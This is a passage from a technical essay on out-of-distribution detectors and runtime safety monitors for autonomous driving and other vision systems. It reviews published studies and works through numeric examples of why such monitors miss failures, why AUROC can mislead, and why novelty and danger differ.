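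### Distances dominated by irrelevant features

Even if the features distinguish a novel object, ordinary variation in the other features can hide the difference in a distance score. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, and a novel object shifts just one of them by 4. The squared distance of familiar images from the average has a mean of about 512 and a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds 16 on average, or half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is only 0.64, and at a false alarm rate of 5 percent the detector misses about 87 percent of the novel objects. A detector that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC of 0.995, but the team would have to know in advance which feature would shift.

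Li and colleagues measured how much detection suffers when the novel inputs aren't known in advance. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and novel features together. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance in only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by an average of over 10 percentage points across the four ImageNet models. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

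The gain isn't available in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the novel inputs the detector is meant to catch. Directions chosen for one kind of novelty also don't carry over to another. The 32 directions that helped one of the vision transformers detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. By analogy, a team that tuned its detector on lost cargo could make it worse at detecting animals.

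The Mahalanobis formula scales differences by ordinary variation, which can make novel classes harder to detect. A novel class scores low if it differs from familiar images mainly in directions where they already vary a lot. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which ignores this variation. At each step, the resulting model described the familiar features less accurately, but its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose.

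*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes the same mechanism and reports a similar gap in 19 settings, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier given labelled examples of the novel class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The gap varied widely. With posts about Macintosh hardware as the novel class, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the labelled classifier scored 0.88. With office memos as the novel class, the best detector reached 0.94 and the labelled classifier 0.99, so the title's "not detectable" is an exaggeration in that case. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and none of the settings involves driving.

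### Confident answers about unknown classes

A softmax has no output for "none of these". With two classes, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), where z is the difference between the two raw outputs. A difference of 6 gives a confidence of 99.8 percent. If a network has learned to tell trucks from cars partly by their height, a tall haystack in the road may produce a large difference and be labelled a truck with high confidence.

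Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on images of cars and trucks and then gave it images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence scores had almost the same distribution for dogs as for trucks, so no detector based on confidence could have told the two apart.

Familiar images with several correct labels cause the opposite error, a false alarm. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, each of which is an ImageNet class, and a network that has to pick one should be unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only such images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. These images also lead indirectly to misses, because they use up much of the allowed false alarm rate. Developers then have to set the threshold higher, and more novel images stay below it.

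With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5 percent, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5 percent of novel images across 14 models and the three collections. Three related scores computed from the raw outputs also missed more than 60 percent on average. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence from a ResNet-50 missed 77 percent. The lowest miss rate on that collection was 45 percent, from the largest model with a score based on its highest raw output. All of these results are better than random flagging, which would miss 95 percent, but the earlier example of a deployed car required a miss rate of under 2 percent.

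A score that combines features and confidence can still miss novel inputs, because confidence is itself computed from the features. If a model gives a dog the features of a cat, both parts of the score will be wrong. When Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised confidence score, the sum helped some models on Textures but brought no clear benefit on the other two collections.

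### Generative models and novel images with high likelihood

Some density methods use a generative model, which learns the distribution of familiar images without class labels. Li and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found such models can assign higher likelihood to novel images than to familiar ones. When this happens, a detector that flags low likelihoods accepts the novel images more readily than the familiar ones.

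A Gaussian example shows how this can happen even if the model is exact. Let each familiar image consist of 3,072 independent numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. For familiar images, this sum is close to 3,072. Now let the novel images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, as if something had reduced the contrast. Their sums are close to 768, so their log densities are about 1,150 higher. Almost every novel image has a higher density under the model than any familiar one, and the AUROC is close to 0.

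The familiar images lie away from the point of highest density, which is the uniform image with every number at 0, because there are so few images near it. A detector could therefore test for typicality instead and flag images whose sum of squares is unusually high or low. This would catch the low-contrast images. But Li and colleagues point out that the sum of squares is only one of many properties a team could check, and that the result depends on which one it chooses. For example, an image in which every number is 1 has a sum of squares of 3,072 and passes. A check on the average of the numbers would flag that image but accept the uniform image with every number at 0.

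A better model of the familiar data can make a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 fits the familiar inputs badly, but it ranks larger values as less likely, which is the best possible ordering for this example, and its AUROC is 0.92. The exact detector does worse because it also flags large negative values, which are rarely novel. Avoiding this would require knowing where the novel inputs lie.

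They observed something similar with real images. They trained several sizes of a generative model called RealNVP on photographs of faces and used pictures of animals and vehicles as the novel inputs. The weakest models detected these inputs poorly, but beyond a certain point, models that assigned higher likelihood to new photographs of faces were worse at detecting the animals and vehicles.

Newer generative models still have this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and the size of its errors can serve as a novelty score. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet. It detected images from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to photographs of textures, the model often restored them accurately, despite not having trained on that collection. They attribute this to such models mainly capturing local relations between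 pixels rather than what an image shows. The same weakness may affect autoencoder detectors such as SelfOracle. If an autoencoder has learned how edges and surfaces look in general, it may rebuild an unfamiliar animal almost as well as a familiar car.

### Larger models, ensembles and sample outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied images represent more properties, so they should discard fewer of the differences that a detector needs. Li and colleagues compared twelve models and found that this is true, but that progress is slow. The largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was pretrained on a vast collection of internet images, yet the oracle's error for it on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5 percent. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle for every model, and irrelevant features caused a large part of the difference.

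Pretraining may improve detection partly because the models have already seen the supposedly novel classes. In a separate comparison of 54 models, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, so they were not really novel to these models. A car's developers can likewise pretrain on pictures of dogs to help its detector flag dogs, but success with dogs is not evidence that it will flag objects missing from the pretraining data.

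Li and colleagues also doubt that disagreement within an ensemble reliably signals novelty, because it shrinks as the models train on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. For a simple linear layer, a hundred times as much data reduces the disagreement on any given input to about a tenth. The overall uncertainty is then mostly doubt about which known class is right, so it fails in the same ways as softmax confidence.

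Their experiment tests this only for the last layer of a network. They kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and used a statistical approximation to represent many plausible last layers for classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network. But they did not train an ensemble of whole networks, which can learn different features when trained separately. Familiar data do not determine how such networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, so they may continue to disagree on those inputs. A score that uses only the disagreement could also still rank inputs in the same order if the disagreement shrank by the same factor everywhere. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the ensembles that robots use, although the objection about fixed features applies whenever all the members have failed to learn the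 same distinction.

Outlier exposure trains the network on sample outliers and penalizes it for being confident about them. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 that classifies ten kinds of object. Detection improved on most collections of novel images but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers. The training also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for instance through blur or fog. This is a serious drawback for a car, because the training that produces more alarms also makes the perception network worse in bad weather.

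Another approach adds a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A network trained this way learns the boundary between its familiar classes and the particular outliers it was shown. For an object unlike either, the answer depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Li and colleagues consider the approach unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where the novelty is different each time.

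### Detectors built on foundation models

The most promising reply to this critique is to give the detector its own network. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, build an input monitor on a vision foundation model, a large image network trained on very broad data for use in many tasks. They run the perception system's training images through the fixed model, fit a distribution to the resulting feature vectors, and flag a new image if its vector has low density under that distribution. Because the foundation model learned to do more than separate roads, cars and people, it may represent what distinguishes a dog even though the driving network does not.

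Keser and colleagues compared four foundation models, combined with five ways of scoring the vectors, against seven existing detectors. They chose foundation models whose pretraining did not include the test data, which avoids the problem with ImageNet-21k. The familiar images were street scenes from Cityscapes. The novel objects came from Lost and Found, a collection of real road hazards, and from artificial objects painted into Cityscapes images. Other tests changed the weather and light, or combined these changes with novel objects. They report that the new monitors identified OOD images better than the existing detectors.

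This is the best evidence for foundation models in driving. It addresses the objection that a driving network may never have learned the relevant features, but it is weaker against the objection about irrelevant features. The monitor summarises a whole scene in one vector, and a small animal in a busy street may change that vector less than moving to another ordinary street does. Lost and Found images may also differ from Cityscapes in more than the lost objects, and the painted objects may contain traces of the software that made them. A monitor could respond to these differences and still miss a real dog. Keser and colleagues also set the threshold with a small number of OOD samples, so the miss rate at that threshold depends partly on which samples they chose.

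A newer test on ordinary photographs removes most of these accidental clues. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents 655 ImageNet validation images, covering 522 kinds of object, that were included through labelling errors and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Two annotators examined each candidate image independently, and a third joined them if they disagreed. These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in how they were collected.

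Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the best combination of classifier and detector missed 64.4 percent of the novel images. It used DINOv3-7B, a foundation model with seven billion parameters, and a refined version of the Mahalanobis score. The best detector for a ResNet-50 missed 80.2 percent. The researchers also tested models that compare images with text descriptions, but even with these included, no combination missed fewer than 51 percent. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from choosing the best of 21 detectors on the test images.

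However, the images are harder than a random sample of novel objects. ImageNet's original human checkers had accepted every image as a member of a known class, and 55 percent show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed or species. The miss rate on lost cargo or fallen trees could be far lower. The study shows that good results on easier collections do not extend to novel objects that closely resemble familiar ones. For one strong classifier, the lowest miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier collection also checked by hand.

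Errors in a benchmark can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, for detecting office memos as novel. But the network had been trained on that class, and the detector's reference data also included memos. After he removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He presents this as complementing Li and colleagues' argument, because a correct test removes the error but not the gap between detectors and a labelled classifier.

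A detector's results also depend on the network it is attached to. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that the interaction between model and detection method accounts for over 20 percent of the variation in detection performance, and that higher accuracy on familiar images did not reliably mean better detection. If a detector uses features from the perception network and the manufacturer updates that network, the miss rate from earlier tests may no longer apply, even if the new network is more accurate. A monitor with its own fixed foundation model avoids this particular problem.

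### Nine detectors on driving images

In April 2026, researchers presented a benchmark of nine widely used detectors for driving systems, using simulated and real driving images, at a software testing conference in Rio de Janeiro. They generated the OOD inputs automatically with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input meant to cause errors. They compared the detectors by AUROC, two other accuracy measures and running time.

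| Detector family | How it scores an image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Distance from familiar images in feature space | Best overall, and consistent across datasets and types of change |
| Density-based | Estimated probability density | Close behind |
| Reconstruction-based | Error in rebuilding the image | Less consistent, especially under attacks and complex changes |
| GAN-based | A generative network trained against a second network that tries to recognise its output as artificial | Less consistent, especially under attacks and complex changes |

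The good results for distances don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies test different kinds of novelty. Rain or fog alters most of an image, so it tends to shift many features at once, which adds up to a large distance. Li and colleagues mostly tested new kinds of object, which may shift only a few features. For a team concerned about weather, the benchmark is a good reason to prefer a distance score to an autoencoder.

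The benchmark's weather transformations and attacks add no new kinds of object to the road, so it gives no miss rate for the dog. It also leaves out familiar objects in strange positions, such as an overturned truck, and road users who behave in unfamiliar ways, such as the pedestrian who runs at the car. Nor does it include hardware and software faults. Hodge and colleagues mention such faults, including sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a software module that reports a temperature in Celsius to a system that uses Fahrenheit.

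Other driving benchmarks cover new objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb et al., 2025) reviews detectors that mark unknown obstacles pixel by pixel. These detectors locate the unusual part of an image, which suits small obstacles better than a single score for the whole frame. The review uses SegmentMeIfYouCan and a benchmark derived from Lost and Found. *OpenAD* collects uncommon objects in 2,000 scenarios from five driving datasets.

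An attacker who knows that a car has a detector can try to keep the novelty score low while causing the perception network to make an error. Tests that attack only the perception network would overstate how well the detector protects against such an attacker.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 can hide

Most of these studies report AUROC, which averages over all pairs of familiar and novel inputs. Suppose detector A gives 95 percent of novel inputs a higher score than any familiar input, and gives the other 5 percent a lower score than any familiar input. A random novel input then outranks a random familiar one with probability

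0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

An AUROC of 0.95 would look good in any of the comparisons above, but a detector can reach it while scoring 5 percent of novel inputs as less novel than every familiar input. A threshold low enough to flag those novel inputs would also flag every familiar one, so the car would never drive without an alarm.

Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.95, but its scores follow two overlapping normal distributions with the same spread. The two detectors behave quite differently:

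| False alarm rate | Miss rate of detector A | Miss rate of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

Detector A misses far fewer novel inputs than detector B at the low false alarm rates that a car needs. Accepting more false alarms would reduce detector B's misses but not detector A's. The AUROC does not show either difference.

The 5 percent of novel inputs that detector A misses also affects the conditional guarantee. In the earlier example, 1 percent of inputs on the road were novel, the system failed on half of the novel inputs it accepted, and the certified failure rate was 1 in 10,000. With detector A set to a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the deployed failure rate among accepted inputs would be about 3.7 times the certified rate, assuming that the car meets the same mixture of novel inputs as in the test. If the missed 5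 percent are exactly the dogs, and dogs are the only novel inputs in some neighbourhood, the detector misses every novel input there. The failure rate is then about 54 times the certified rate, assuming that the system still fails on half of them.

A high overall score on a real collection can hide failure on a whole category in the same way. Li and colleagues found that all the confidence scores they tried were close to chance on photographs of striped surfaces, one of the 47 equally sized categories in Textures. If a detector perfectly separated the other 46 categories from in-distribution images but performed at chance on stripes, its AUROC for the whole collection would still be 0.989.

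## Why novelty and danger are different things

Suppose a detector flagged every novel input and no familiar ones. Its AUROC would be 1 and its miss rate zero, so the second premise would hold. The car could still fail without an alarm, because its perception network also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. The third premise, that the model is reliable on inputs the detector accepts, is about the network's errors, which a novelty score measures only indirectly.

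### Four combinations

An input can be familiar or novel, and the system can handle it well or badly:

| | Handled | Mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A car ahead slows down in daylight, and the network marks it correctly | A pedestrian steps out between parked vans, as in many training images, and the network labels her as part of a van |
| Novel | Pedestrians wear winter coats, which the summer training images lack, and the network still finds them all | A dog runs across the road, and the network labels it "road" |

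A perfect novelty detector separates familiar inputs from novel ones (the rows of this table), but a safety engineer wants to separate safe inputs from dangerous ones (the columns). The detector accepts the pedestrian between the vans, so the system fails without warning. It also flags the winter coats, so the car may stop for no reason. Ferreira and colleagues likewise conclude that out-of-distribution data are not always dangerous and in-distribution data are not always safe.

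This limits how strong a conditional guarantee can be. If the network fails on 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs, it also fails on 1 in 1,000 of the inputs that the perfect detector accepts. Lowering the threshold helps only if the network fails more often on familiar inputs with higher scores. The team would discover this problem during calibration, because it could not certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

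Errors are not always dangerous either. If the network misses a pedestrian standing well back on the sidewalk, the error may have no effect on how the car drives.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions, and that novelty is only a proxy for error. A proxy makes sense when the real quantity is hard to measure, but a team with labelled test images can run the network on them and count the errors.

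They tested the proxy by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they already knew which images were novel. They used three collections of small photographs as familiar data and combined each with nine sets of OOD images, which contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each combination gave 54 scenarios. In more than half of the scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector missed over 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more in the scenarios with altered images or adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

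The miss rate of 7 percent depends on how common novel images are in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of familiar images and on every novel one. If half of the images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 95 percent of the errors. If 1 percent are novel, as in the earlier example of a deployed car, it catches only 17 percent, because most errors now occur on familiar images.

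Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the networks' errors or to detect OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input whose features fall outside, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. A team that wanted to catch errors but relied on a novelty benchmark could therefore choose the wrong detector.

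One of the networks tested misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

However, changing the goal does not by itself produce a good monitor. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

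### Errors that nobody has recorded

The main objection to predicting errors is that a team can only study errors it has already seen, and this applies most directly to monitors that learn from errors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the perception component and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor needs examples of risky outputs to learn from. If the recorded errors come from fog and low sun, it may learn to recognise those conditions and rate a dog on a clear day as low risk.

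The monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested avoid part of this problem because they learn only from the training images and need no examples of errors. But evaluating them still requires known errors. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors in a labelled test set may catch far fewer on kinds of input missing from that set. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in such tests, which extends the evaluation, but only to the kinds of novelty the team has thought of.

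In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) give a related reason for training their failure predictor only on normal driving. They consider failures too varied, and partly too unexpected, to collect a representative sample of them.

Counting errors is therefore a better test than measuring novelty wherever a team has labelled examples. Novelty is still a useful warning about inputs for which the team has no labelled examples, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as evidence that the network is right.

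### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that stops the car constantly would catch every error, so an evaluation has to count both the errors it catches and the correct predictions it rejects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows a prediction, and M the progress the system makes on its task. Averaged over the situations in the operational design domain (ODD), the measures are

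- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. The safety gain can be negative, for example if needless emergency braking causes more collisions than the monitor prevents.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a car, because that would require predicting everything that follows each output. For single images, Dario and colleagues use a simplified version that counts the output for each image as either right or wrong. The safety gain is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and rejected, the residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted, and the availability cost is the share that are right and rejected.

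Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images. A monitor rejects 30 of those and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The safety gain is 0.03, the residual hazard 0.02 and the availability cost 0.095. The failure rate among accepted inputs follows from the three numbers:

R = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost) = 0.02 / 0.875 = 2.3 percent

The monitor catches 60 percent of the errors and reduces the failure rate from 5 to 2.3 percent. Both figures weight all errors equally. If ten of the 50 errors involve pedestrians on the road and the monitor misses all ten, its scores are the same, but it does not protect those pedestrians. The simplified version also counts every rejected error as a gain, so it leaves out any harm that an alarm causes.

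### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used these measures in 2026 to compare the three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images.

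The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range for landing. The OOD monitor used the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image. The model-scope monitor, a box-type monitor, compared the network's internal values for each detected runway with those from correct detections in training.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure rate among accepted images |
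|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The three monitors caught similar numbers of errors, but the monitor of model scope rejected less than half as many correct images as either of the others. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. That is slightly less than the 51 percent expected if each monitor caught its share of the errors independently.

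The last column, which follows from the other three, is much less encouraging. A conditional guarantee depends on the failure rate among accepted images, and all three monitors together reduced that rate only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent, by rejecting 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, while the monitors achieved 0.097. The OOD monitor alone was barely better than random rejection: 21.5 percent of the images it rejected were wrong, compared with 20.2 percent of all images.

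In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted all the test images with brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three severities. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react and they left it out. Four of the 15 results show the range:

| Corruption | Share wrong without a monitor | OOD: safety gain / availability cost | Model scope: safety gain / availability cost |
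|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.098 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

The ranking changed because the source of the errors changed. In the first experiment, many errors came from weaknesses of the network on clean images, which brightness and edges do not reveal. In the second, the corruption altered these properties. Under severe brightness or noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. It needs no information about the network to do this, but it also rejects many images that the network would have got right. In severe fog, it rejected two thirds of all images needlessly. But medium frosted blur changed the four properties too little, so the OOD monitor missed 85 percent of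 the errors and did no better than the monitor of model scope.

The model-scope monitor did worst under noise. At the highest severity, it caught only 6 percent of the errors, and the failure rate among the images it accepted was 89 percent, higher than the 82 percent without any monitor. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. This monitor's design probably made the problem worse, because it examines only detected runways and so raises no alarm when noise prevents the network from finding any.

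They recommend first using an OOD monitor to remove clearly unusual images, then applying the model-scope monitor to the rest. This is sensible because each monitor makes up for a weakness in the other. But they concede that the combined monitors reject too many images that the model handles correctly to be used in a safety-critical system. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better scoring methods might improve the results considerably.

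### Failure predictors in driving simulators

In driving, the failures that matter are crashes and departures from the road, and a single wrong output may cause neither. Researchers who want to predict these failures mostly use simulators, because public driving recordings contain hardly any crashes.

SelfOracle, the autoencoder detector, scores how novel an image is, but Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested it as a predictor of driving failures. They let three driving networks steer around three tracks and varied the light and weather gradually over 60 seconds. They divided the images into windows of about three seconds and counted an alarm as correct if it fell in a window shortly before a failure. The experiment favours SelfOracle because darkness, rain and snow make the image harder to rebuild and the road harder to follow, so novelty and danger rise together.

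Novelty and danger do not rise together when the fault lies in the driving network. For a given image, SelfOracle gives the same score whichever network is steering. *ThirdEye* presents a predictor that takes the network into account by computing an attention map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. In normal driving, the map concentrates on the lane edges, but before a failure it tends to spread into the background. ThirdEye turns each map into a single score, such as its average brightness or its change since the previous frame, and sets a threshold from the scores in normal driving.

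Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on more than 350 failures in the same simulator. Some came from bad weather or light, and others from driving networks they had deliberately damaged. ThirdEye predicted up to 98 percent of the failures, as much as three seconds ahead, and caught 30 percent more than SelfOracle. For the damaged networks, it caught 85 percent more on average. These networks drove badly on familiar roads, so their failures belong in the "familiar and mishandled" cell of the table above, where a novelty score is expected to fail.

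The result is good evidence that a failure predictor should monitor the driving network, but it doesn't show how well ThirdEye would work on a finished product. Deliberate damage may disturb attention maps more than the gaps in a well-trained network do. If a network has never learned to detect dogs, its attention may stay on the lane edges as usual while a dog crosses the road.

### When the model and the detector fail together

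A safety argument often multiplies two rates. If the model fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the detector misses 1 failure in 10, then silent failures seem to occur on 1 input in 10,000. The exact formula is

P(failure and no alarm) = P(failure) × P(no alarm | failure).

The second factor is the miss rate on this model's own failures, in the conditions where the car will drive. If the team measured the 1-in-10 miss rate on a public collection of novel images, or on the failures of an earlier model, it may not apply. In the worst case, the detector misses every failure of this model, and silent failures occur on 1 input in 1,000, as often as they would without a detector.

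A useful detector has to raise alarms far more often when the model is failing than when it is not. Engineers sometimes hope that alarms will at least be statistically independent of failures, but such a detector would be no better than flagging inputs at random. If the model failed on 10 in 10,000 inputs and the detector flagged 5 percent of all inputs independently of those failures, it would still miss an average of 9.5 failures per 10,000 inputs.

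The worst case, an error with no alarm, can occur when the detector uses the network's own features. If those features are nearly the same for a dog as for asphalt, the network will label the dog "road" and the detector will score the image as familiar. The model-scope monitor probably failed on noisy runway images for a similar reason.

Separate networks reduce this risk but do not remove it. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it shares only a training set with the driving network. The comparison with ThirdEye suggests that this is a disadvantage for recognising the driving network's own faults. Stocco and colleagues add that a monitor and a driving network may generalise differently, so the monitor may handle an unfamiliar scene easily and raise no alarm while the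 driving network fails. A designer therefore has to choose between a detector that may share the driving network's weaknesses and one that has little information about them.

Four practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said that they could see only the inputs and outputs of their machine-learning model, which rules out any monitor that needs internal features. Another objected to relying on the monitor for safety at all: "so the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead".

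A team can measure the detector's miss rate on the model's own failures, but this takes many inputs. To be 95 percent confident that the detector misses at most 1 failure in 10, the team needs to see it catch 29 independent failures without a miss. If the model fails on 1 input in 1,000, collecting those failures takes about 29,000 inputs. Testing the whole system directly takes about 30,000 trials without a silent failure (one the detector misses) to show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, so measuring the two rates separately saves very little testing. It saves more only if the team takes the failures from another source, and then the measured miss rate may be wrong.

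Search tools can find failures faster. The tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) looks for near misses in the CARLA simulator, then varies the conditions around each one until the car crashes. It exposed 38 percent more failures than a search guided by an existing failure predictor. A team could run its detector on these crashes to learn which kinds the detector fails to flag. But the crashes cluster around near misses that the tool selected, so the share the detector fails to flag does not estimate its miss rate on the road.

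### A better driver can make its monitor less effective

A detector's miss rate can become outdated even if nobody changes the detector. Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of a million inputs, 900 times because of fog and 100 times because of unusual objects. The detector misses 2 percent of the fog failures and 82 percent of the others, so it misses 100 failures overall, or 10 percent. The team then trains the model on more foggy images, and the fog failures drop to 90. The model now fails only 190 times, but the detector misses about 84 of those failures, or 44 percent. A team that still assumes a 10 percent miss rate will expect 19 missed failures, less than a quarter of the true number.

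The change in this example still makes the car slightly safer. It would make the car less safe if the new training also raised failures on unusual objects from 100 to 150. The model would then fail 240 times instead of 1,000, but silent failures would increase from 100 to about 125.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers saved a driving network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner and a fixed braking rule without machine learning. They ran every version through 2,400 scenarios until the car crashed or arrived. They replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds, and recorded the share of crashes it prevented, which they call its coverage.

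The following figures compare the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without a monitor:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

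In the heavier traffic, the fifth version caused 26 percent fewer crashes than the second when each ran without the monitor, but 18 percent more when each ran with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. Across all traffic levels, combining the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor's coverage for the second version would have underestimated the true crash rate by 39 percent. Terrosi and colleagues call the idea of assessing the two parts separately "illusory".

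The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment shared no sensor or learned features with the driving network, so designing the two separately does not guarantee that the monitor's miss rate will stay the same from one version of the network to the next. However, the cars crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training run. The experiment therefore shows that the miss rate can change between versions, but not how common this is in mature systems. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and conclude that a manufacturer has to test the network and its monitor together after every change to the network.

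## When deployment no longer matches the calibration data

The fourth premise is that the inputs the detector accepts on the road resemble those it accepted in the calibration data. The theorems behind the bounds assume a strict version of this called exchangeability, which means that the order of the inputs must not matter. Working robots routinely violate it. Several methods avoid this assumption, but each relies on a different one or gives a weaker guarantee.

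### How exchangeability breaks

Video violates exchangeability even when conditions stay the same, because consecutive frames are correlated. To see how much evidence this costs, suppose the correlation between failures k frames apart is φᵏ. A failure rate from n frames is then about as precise as one from

n(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent frames. With φ = 0.99, 30,000 frames are worth about 150 independent ones. If none of those 150 failed, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence would be 2 percent, not 1 in 10,000.

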